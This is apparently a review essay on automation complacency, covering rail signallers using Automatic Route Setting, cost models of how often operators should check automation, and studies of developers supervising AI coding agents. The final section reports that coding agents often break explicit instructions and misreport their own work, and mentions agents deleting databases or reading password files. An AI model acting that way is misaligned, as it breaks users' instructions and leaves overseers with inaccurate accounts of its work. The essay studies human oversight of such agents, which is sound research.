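- **Elementary failures** are faults in the automation itself. A program contains an error, for example, or loses power.
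- **Systemic failures** come from the way the automation interacts with the equipment around it. A faulty sensor may supply a wrong reading, to which the automation responds exactly as its designers intended.
- **Interaction breakdowns** happen when the design doesn't suit the people using it, as when an autopilot enters a mode that the pilots can't easily recognise.

One of the best-known systemic failures is the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle while it was still in the air. On a narrow definition the throttle did not fail, because it did what it should do at the indicated height. The same is true of the autopilot on the *Royal Majesty*, which correctly followed a position that was wrong. The narrow definition would therefore exclude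 some of the accidents that first made people worry about complacency.

The paper drew 15 commentaries. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted an even broader approach that would place failures within a system of several people and machines. Van Paassen and colleagues proposed a complementary classification. Skraaning and Jamieson resisted broadening the idea much further, because a definition that covers every bad outcome gives experimenters little guidance about what to test.

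Research on driving supports Skraaning and Jamieson's complaint that experiments lack variety, though not quite in its original form. They had suggested that researchers nearly always stage a sudden, unexplained loss of the automation. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on automated driving and found that interaction breakdowns were the most common type of failure, while only two studies used systemic failures.

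Experiments also tend to make automation fail at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. Since expecting low reliability helped people notice the failure in Bowden's air traffic experiment, random failures may make skilled workers look more complacent than they would be with equipment they know.

But greater realism could also reveal more complacency. When a sensor gives a plausible wrong reading, the automation appears to be working normally, and the operator may have to compare several displays to find the problem. A student watching for a gauge to leave its normal range has an easier task. The variety of real failures is a good reason not to apply laboratory percentages to a control room, but we can't infer from it whether the true figures are higher or lower.

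Nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to the kinds of failure in the classification. Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledge this, and the Halden programme has begun testing how operators respond to systemic failures. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) examined how the level of automation affects workload and trust in simulated nuclear plant operation. Neither measure can show whether an operator would notice that the procedure system had reported an open valve as closed.

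## Rail signallers observed at work, and how much checking is enough

Many British rail signallers have worked with their automation for years, whereas the nuclear operators in the disputed experiment used a procedure system that was new to them. Researchers have also observed the signallers at work on ordinary days.

A signaller looks after the trains in one area from a workstation with several screens. Each train needs a route, which is set by moving the points and clearing the signals ahead of it. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has done much of this work in modern signalling centres since the late 1980s, according to Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*. ARS looks up each train's planned path in the timetable and sets the route as the train arrives. If two trains need the same track, it works out which should go first. In normal running it can handle every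 timetabled train, and the signaller checks that it is sending the right trains the right way in the right order.

A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks any route that conflicts with one already set, whether a signaller or the automatic route setting system (ARS) tries to set it. If ARS sets a poor route, the result is therefore usually a delay rather than a collision.

ARS doesn't show which route it is about to set, so signallers rely on experience to judge when to step in. They can set a route before ARS does. They can also put a "reminder" on a signal, which is meant to keep trains off a stretch of track for safety but also stops ARS from using it. They rarely switch ARS off altogether, except in extreme disruption.

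### Ninety minutes at the workstation

Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. Three signallers took part twice, which made 24 sessions. Each session ran from 4:30 to 6:00 in the afternoon, and an observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
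|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the screens | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time (nothing to do with signalling) | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

Signallers at one centre also spent 3% to 9% of their time on level-crossing cameras. The observer recorded monitoring only when the signaller was doing nothing else, so the 48% excludes any glances at the screens during a phone call.

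Interventions took up about eight minutes of the average session. Most lasted around eight seconds, which implies roughly 60 per session, or one every minute and a half. The signallers were therefore far more involved than the students in the three-window task, who had nothing to do about the meters unless the computer failed. But signallers may have intervened because they preferred a different order of trains, so an intervention doesn't prove that ARS was about to make a mistake.

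When signallers left the workstation, they were away for about a minute on average and never more than 2 minutes 55 seconds. The longest anyone sat at the desk without signalling was 4 minutes 35 seconds. Balfe and colleagues concluded that signallers are unwilling to neglect monitoring. The researcher's presence may have made them more careful, although they also chatted to the researcher, which counted as quiet time.

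The observer classed monitoring as active when the signaller was sitting up (21% of the time) and passive when sitting back (27%). Posture is a crude guide to attention. In a pilot study, some signallers leaned back with their hands behind their heads, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they were looking at the screens. But signallers often intervened straight after a passive spell, so they must have been noticing some of what was happening.

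Signallers at the same workstation handled almost the same traffic but behaved very differently. Balfe and colleagues attribute this to the individual, but the evidence from the three signallers who took part twice is mixed. One behaved almost identically both times. Another behaved differently in the two sessions, but there was disruption during one of them. The third behaved very differently at the same workstation on two days when the trains were running smoothly. A single session may therefore be weak evidence of whether someone is habitually a careful monitor.

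### Understanding, faith and leaving ARS alone

After the session, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. Their overall trust in it was neutral, and three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. They all agreed that it performs well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it copes with disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. So at least five years with a system that usually works had not led them to trust it in all conditions. This might be surprising given the definition in Wiener's paper, in which experience contributes to complacency.

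Balfe and colleagues then compared 19 signallers, contrasting those who did most of each activity with those who did least, relative to others at the same workstation. Those who intervened least gave more favourable answers on seven of the statements, including more disagreement with a negative one about unpredictability. They reported more trust in ARS and a better understanding of how it works and why it makes its decisions. They also reported more faith that it would deal with situations even when they had no reason to expect it to.

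Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to find ARS easy to understand. They were also more confident that it was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this may matter for complacency, because people who understand the automation better and have more faith in it seem more content to let it run unmonitored. However, signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little did not differ significantly on any statement.

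The evidence on quiet time is weak. If the statements were independent, comparing two groups on 19 of them would produce at least two significant differences by chance about a quarter of the time. One of the two differences also falls almost exactly on the usual 5% threshold. The seven differences for intervention are harder to explain by chance, although signallers who like ARS may give favourable answers to many of the statements.

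Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence for trust in real safety-critical systems, whereas laboratory studies had found reliability and competence most important. The two kinds of study are hard to compare on this point because laboratory experimenters give some people a reliable aid and others an unreliable one to measure the effect of reliability. The signallers all had much the same system, and it rarely broke down. Reliability could therefore be essential to their trust without explaining why some of them intervened more than others. Even so, the groups differed on one of the statements about reliability nearly as clearly as on those about understanding.

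The questionnaire also measured how well signallers thought they understood ARS, and some may have misjudged their understanding. Those who intervened least tended to agree more that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, even though it does not show which route it will set next. This may only mean that they disagreed less strongly than the others. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people who feel they understand a system can always judge when to leave it alone.

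The study can't show whether the signallers who looked away missed anything, because Balfe and colleagues staged no automation failures and did not count the mistakes that ARS made. Trains ran without problems in 13 of the 24 sessions, and only three sessions had major infrastructure problems.

### Three levels of automation in a simulator

An experiment published online in 2014 came closer to a laboratory study while keeping the real automation. Balfe et al. tested six signallers from a large London signal box on the railway's training and assessment simulator. Each signaller worked the same half-hour of the timetable under three conditions, with the order varied between signallers. In one, they set every route by hand. In another, they could use "auto-routes", which send every arriving train along a fixed path until the signaller cancels it. In the third, they had automatic route setting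 (ARS). Halfway through each run, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it.

| Measure | By hand | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload rating (1 to 9) | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Passive monitoring per 15 minutes | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |
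| Use of the trackerball per 15 minutes | 389 seconds | 185 seconds | 108 seconds |

These results confirm, with skilled workers and real automation, the finding of many laboratory experiments that automation reduces workload and improves performance. The signallers performed significantly worse by hand than with either ARS or auto-routes. The difference between ARS and auto-routes was not significant, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes.

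The experiment also gave some support to the idea of "clumsy" automation, which helps most when people need it least. After the platform closed, the average workload rating rose from 1.8 to 3.7 with ARS and from 4.4 to 5.5 when signallers worked by hand. ARS still left signallers with the lowest workload, but its advantage shrank when the work became difficult.

Signallers working by hand did almost no passive monitoring, presumably because nothing changed on the screens unless they changed it. With ARS, they spent about two-fifths of their time on it, although this varied widely between individuals. Passive monitoring fell sharply when the platform closed, and active monitoring rose to about the same level as in the other conditions. Balfe et al. think that signallers save effort by watching in a relaxed way while little is happening and pay closer attention when the work demands it.

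That seems a sensible way to work with a system known to handle disruption badly. Signallers using ARS also placed more reminders, which Balfe et al. interpret as a way of controlling it. They were keeping ARS away from the place where it was likely to go wrong. But a researcher had told them about the closure, and nothing would have prompted them to pay closer attention if ARS had sent one train to the wrong platform on a quiet afternoon.

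Like the observations, the experiment is limited as a test of complacency because nobody made ARS fail. The simulator also produced only one performance score for the whole half-hour, so the results don't show whether ARS still helped after the platform closed. With six participants, only large effects would have been reliable.

### Whether a person who looks away is complacent

Signallers spent over a fifth of their time on things unrelated to signalling. If one of them had been chatting while ARS sent a train the wrong way, an investigator might well call that complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that such a judgement would be too hasty, and Moray developed the argument in 2003.

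Even someone who divides their attention perfectly between several things will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens, and will notice it late or not at all. So a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person was checking less often than the best possible rate. People can also check too often, which Moray called scepticism, and this takes time from other tasks.

In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki also object that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

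### A simple model of checking

The best rate of checking depends on how often the automation fails and how serious a failure is. The following model is only an illustration and does not come from Moray's papers.

Suppose a worker checks an automated system every T hours. Each check costs c, because it takes time from other work. The automation fails f times an hour on average, and a failure costs k for every hour that it goes undetected. A failure is equally likely to happen at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts half an interval before the worker finds it. The total cost per hour is:

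cost = c/T + fkT/2

Frequent checks make the first term large, and infrequent checks make the second term large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

best T = √(2c/(fk))

With c = 1 and k = 200, the best interval between checks is 6 minutes if the automation fails once an hour, and one hour if it fails once in 100 hours.

Suppose an experimenter counts a failure as missed if nobody notices it within 10 minutes. A worker who checks every 6 minutes will miss none, while one who checks every hour will miss five out of six, although both are checking exactly as often as they should. So the common finding that people miss a larger share of failures when automation is more reliable is not enough to show that they have become complacent.

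A low failure rate doesn't justify infrequent checks if a failure would be disastrous. If the automation fails once in 100 hours but k is 20,000, the best interval between checks is again 6 minutes. It is hard to think of realistic numbers that would justify the *Royal Majesty*'s officers going more than a day without an effective check on the GPS.

The loss from making a check, c, depends on what else the worker has to do. If c rises from 1 to 4, the best interval between checks doubles. This fits the student experiment in which people caught nearly all the failures when the meters were their only task. It also fits the signallers, who seemed to monitor less when they had a distraction, usually someone to talk to. Some of their monitoring may have been a way to fill spare time, in which case they would have lost little by giving it up.

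The total cost also changes slowly near the best interval. Checking half or twice as often as the ideal raises it by only 25%. The signaller who monitored most spent about 4.6 times as long on it as the one who monitored least. If the number of checks is proportional to that time, and the best rate is about 2.1 times that of the signaller who monitored least, both signallers would be within about 30% of the lowest possible cost. Large differences between workers are therefore weak evidence that some of them are complacent.

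All this assumes that the worker knows how often the automation fails. A worker who believes that it fails once in 100 hours, when it really fails once an hour, will check once an hour, at a cost of 101 per hour instead of 20. Checking once an hour would be the best choice if the belief were true. The study of near-perfect automation suggested that people who miss failures are unlikely to correct such a belief. Calling this worker complacent seems fair if they had no good reason for the belief, which is close to the "unjustified assumption" in the ASRS definition.

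### Applying a standard to the student experiments

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used a more detailed cost model to reassess earlier results from a simulated flight task with one automated part. Under this model, the checking patterns of people whose automation had constant, high reliability were more costly than those of other participants. But their checking became more efficient over time, which is inconsistent with complacency, according to the paper.

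That is evidence against one explanation of complacency, in which people decide early that a machine is reliable and then stop questioning it. It doesn't show that their checking was good enough. By Moray's standard, someone who checks too little is complacent even if they are improving.

In the paper's model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas the simple model above predicts longer intervals when failures are rarer. A deadline could explain the difference. In the students' three-window task, which had a ten-second limit, checking every ten seconds would catch every malfunction, and checking half as often would catch half. Each check therefore has the same value up to a rate of one every ten seconds, and more frequent checks add nothing. The best interval stays at ten seconds until failures become so rare that checking isn't worthwhile.

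The original complacency experiment is also harder to explain away with Moray's argument than it might seem. The variable group caught far more failures than the constant group without doing worse on the other tasks, so the constant group probably checked too little. The extra checking may still have had a drawback too small for the experiment to detect.

### Counting the checks

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey responded to Moray's challenge in 2008 by directly measuring the checks that engineering students made. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises the results and describes a later version of the task, which simulates the life-support system in a space capsule.

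The system runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve. An alarm then comes on, and an aid gives a diagnosis. The student can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. These stay hidden until the student clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds, so every check leaves a record.

Each kind of fault has its own symptoms, and two to four particular readings are enough to confirm or reject most diagnoses. The experimenters can therefore compare the readings a student needed with the ones the student opened. This avoids the circular reasoning that Merritt and colleagues worried about, because a student can be found to have checked too little even when the aid is right and no error follows.

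By this standard the students checked too little. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of them followed it. Those who did had tended to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. Only a minority of the students who had opened all the necessary readings made the error. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who hadn't.

This is a good reply to the charge that researchers infer complacency only from missed failures. It doesn't fully meet Moray's demand, because the standard is the amount of checking needed to know whether the diagnosis is right, and finding out may not be worth the time. Suppose verifying a diagnosis takes 15 seconds and a wrong repair wastes 90 seconds. Verification then saves time only if the aid is wrong more than one time in six. The students also had other tasks while they dealt with a fault. Some may have checked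 about the right amount for a computer exercise, though far too little for a real capsule with people in it.

Seeing the aid fail may also give only narrow protection. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave some of their 24 participants practice with an aid that sometimes failed to raise the alarm, and only told the others that failures might occur. The practice made people less complacent about missing alarms and reduced their omission errors, but it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses or reduce their commission errors. According to Manzey and colleagues, 75% of participants in this study followed a wrong diagnosis.

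If the same is true of skilled workers, their experience protects them mainly against the kinds of failure they have met before. Signallers have learned that ARS copes badly with disruption, but this may not prepare them for a mistake it makes in normal running.

Manzey and colleagues also found that people can make enough checks and still miss a wrong diagnosis. In their first experiment, with 56 more engineering students, incomplete checking appeared whether the aid only diagnosed the fault or also carried out the repair. A second experiment suggested that some people discount a reading that contradicts the aid, and that others open the reading without taking it in. Counting how often a signaller looks at a screen would miss both problems, as would tracking a controller's eye movements.

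Neither of Balfe's studies measured signallers' checks against a standard, but an experiment in the training simulator could. The signallers Balfe interviewed reported problems caused by poor programming and planning data. An experimenter could give ARS the wrong platform for one train, leave the signaller's own timetable correct, and record whether the signaller corrected the route in time. The same signallers would also route similar trains by hand, to show how often they send one to the wrong platform themselves.

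A railway would also be a good place to estimate the best rate of checking. ARS makes routing decisions all day, so its mistakes should be easier to count than those of a system that fails once in several years. Most of its mistakes cause minutes of delay, which are much easier to put a value on than a plane crash or a missed cancer.

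## Software developers supervising AI coding agents

Software developers also supervise automation that makes many small mistakes, and their tools record much of what they do. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that can act on a developer's computer. The developer asks for something in ordinary language, such as a password reset page. The agent then reads and edits the code, runs commands and tests, and stops when it has finished or needs an answer. A request and the work that follows it make up one *turn*. Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Half of its turns last less than about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts more than 40 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In a later report, Anthropic put average use of the tool at 20 hours a week.

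*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on interviews with developers to identify four forms of supervision: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval, interrupt the agent mid-task and check the finished code. Many have other things to do while the agent works. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube during that time.

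A developer who approves a harmful command makes a commission error. One who overlooks a bug because no test failed makes an omission error.

### How often coding agents go wrong

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched the records of 20,574 real sessions for failures that led the developer to object. They found 16,118, or about four for every five sessions. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these failures, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23%, and written faulty code in 18% (some failures were of more than one kind). Misreporting is like a procedure system showing an open valve as closed. The true number of failures must be higher, because the count leaves out any that the developer missed or corrected without objecting.

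*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their records. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its work in another 45.7%. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the projects. The study overlaps with that of Tang and colleagues, who used an earlier release of the same records for part of their sample.

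The computer in the original student experiment missed about 12% of malfunctions at its more reliable setting. This figure is not directly comparable with a share of turns, but a coding agent that draws an objection in nearly half its turns is hardly more reliable than the students' computer. The criticism that laboratory automation fails unrealistically often is therefore weak here, at least for ordinary mistakes.

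Supervising a coding agent most resembles baggage screening when the failures are dangerous, because those seem to be rare. Tang and colleagues judged that about nine in ten of the failures they found made developers do extra work or trust the agent less, but did no irreversible damage. A developer who approves commands all day may see very few that would delete something important.

### Approval and interruption

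Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, using all interactive sessions by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

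Experience here means prior use of the product, and the figures cover hobbyists as well as professionals. Anthropic published the analysis five months after the sign-up date, so the most experienced users, those who had reached 750 sessions, had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, in which case individuals change less than the figures suggest. Some of the change may also only reflect people discovering the setting, since manual approval is the default.

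Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "active monitoring".

The less flattering reading is that experienced users monitor less. Someone who has switched off permission requests can no longer refuse an action before it starts, so they can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if users stopped fewer mistakes overall, so the near doubling of the interruption rate doesn't show that users are more watchful. The technology news site The Decoder still understated the change when it summarised the same data as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

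A simple formula shows why:

interruption rate = e × h + (1 − e) × g

Here e is the share of turns in which the agent goes wrong, h is the share of those turns that the user interrupts, and g is the share of other turns that the user interrupts. Complacency would lower h, but the records give only the overall interruption rate. Suppose h is 40% and g is 1%. If the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns, the user interrupts 4.9% of all turns, and if it goes wrong in 20%, the user interrupts 8.8%. Harder tasks alone could produce almost exactly the rise that Anthropic found, and the company acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. If the agent went wrong in 30% of turns, the interruption rate would still be about 9% even if h had fallen to 28%.

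Many interruptions are also for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users had enough help to continue alone or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct, or because they trusted the agent more. A rise in interventions is ambiguous for the same reason.

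### What the permission requests were worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If new users were approving every request without reading it, experienced users lost very little oversight by turning the requests off.

If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would accept exactly that many. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show that users had stopped checking, just as agreement alone didn't show deference among the baggage screeners. We would need to know what share of the harmful requests users accepted.

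Developers may also be checking the agent's work after it stops rather than while it runs. Baumann and colleagues' records contain about ten objections to the agent's work for every interruption, so most correction came after the agent had stopped. A developer who approves everything and never interrupts may still read every line of the finished code. But reading the code can't undo a command that has already deleted a database, and it may not reveal that the agent read a file of passwords.

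*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

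Approving one type of action without a close look may be sensible. An agent does no harm by reading an ordinary source file, and the best rate of checking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The survey also relied on developers' own accounts, and the airline pilots showed how far such accounts can be from what people do. It is still useful evidence that careful supervision of one part of a job doesn't guarantee careful supervision of the rest.

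Researchers would have to measure the share of the agent's mistakes that users catch, whether by refusing an action, interrupting or correcting the code afterwards, to decide between the two readings of Anthropic's records. They would need a list of mistakes that included those users missed, such as bugs found months later. They would then follow the same users as they gained experience, on tasks of similar difficulty. If experienced users caught as many mistakes as before, and caught them in time, they would only have changed how they supervise the agent. A company could get a clearer answer by planting harmless faults, as airports do when they project fictional weapons into X-ray images, and switching on automatic approval for a random half of sessions.

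### Professional reviewers with and without AI

The best experiment that included developers working without AI had the AI review code rather than write it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 people who had worked as professional developers and had 11 years of programming experience on average. The participants reviewed short programs in which the experimenters had planted 48 faults. Some faults were bugs, but most only made the code harder to maintain. The participants worked either without help, with a review written by ChatGPT, or with a list of every planted fault that the experimenters falsely presented as an automated review. Each condition had 24 reviews, covering the same programs.

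Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted faults. With ChatGPT's review they also found 50%, but the review already contained 42% on average, so they evidently added very little of their own. They also kept to the places ChatGPT pointed out, commenting on 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 when they worked alone.

This looks like complacency, but the overall figures aren't enough to establish it. If the medians are treated as averages, developers who kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings would have found only about 14% of the faults it missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). Whether the AI made them worse at finding those faults depends on how many they would have found alone. If unaided developers found 60% of the faults that ChatGPT caught, they must have found about 43% of those it missed, so using the AI reduced detection of the missed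 faults by nearly 30 percentage points. If unaided developers found all the faults that ChatGPT caught, using it made no difference to detection of the ones it missed. The true effect is probably in between, since faults that are hard for a language model to find are often hard for people too.

The overall comparison is also imprecise. If the detection rate without ChatGPT is 50%, the published regression is compatible with a rate from about 33% to 66% with its help. The model was GPT-4. Today's much stronger models would miss fewer faults, but reviewers would have more reason to expect that they had missed none.

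### Programmers supervising an agent

Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment came closer to everyday work with an agent. Each of 36 programmers used one to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a "silent" error that the checks didn't catch. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

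The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but what they did was often too general to help, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases they produced a result that exposed the error but didn't recognise what it meant, much like the engineering students who opened the right reading without taking it in. Of the 43 solutions that still contained a silent error, 34 had a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

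Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. People who had used agents more did no better than those who had used them less. This suggests that programming skill helps more than experience with agents, but the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers and did not specifically recruit professionals.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is at most weak evidence that a single success can undo the effect of a failure.

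Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers from various professions on a narrower task. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each programmer judged ten assertions written by a language model, half of them wrong. They recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were equally confident about both. These percentages give a d′ of about 0.6, so the programmers could partly tell the two apart but were too ready to accept assertions as correct.

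Neither experiment had a manual condition, so the errors may have been hard to find with or without AI. Difficulty must account for some of the misses, because the share of silent errors that programmers fixed ranged from 8% on one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks to 75% on another. A manual condition is harder to design here than in a gauge-monitoring experiment, because developers who write their own code make different mistakes from the agent's. The closest equivalent would be to give another group the same faulty code and tell them a human colleague wrote it.

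### Professionals and students

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students and professionals saw the same four security flaws and chose between two AI-written fixes for each. The fixes had no planted faults and had passed the relevant tests, so the experiment measured which fix participants preferred, not whether they could detect faults. After each choice, the experimenters falsely told participants that a person had written one of the fixes. Some then switched to that fix, and a few admitted to a bias against AI. Usable answers came from 79 students and only 14 professionals, so the experiment could reveal only large differences between the two groups.

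People who distrust AI don't necessarily check its work. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), 61 students wrote programs with an assistant rigged to suggest insecure code. All but three submitted the insecure code, including 28 of the 31 who had said they distrusted the security of AI-written code. The three who avoided it had also expressed distrust. No professional developers did the same task, so it is unknown how many would have noticed.
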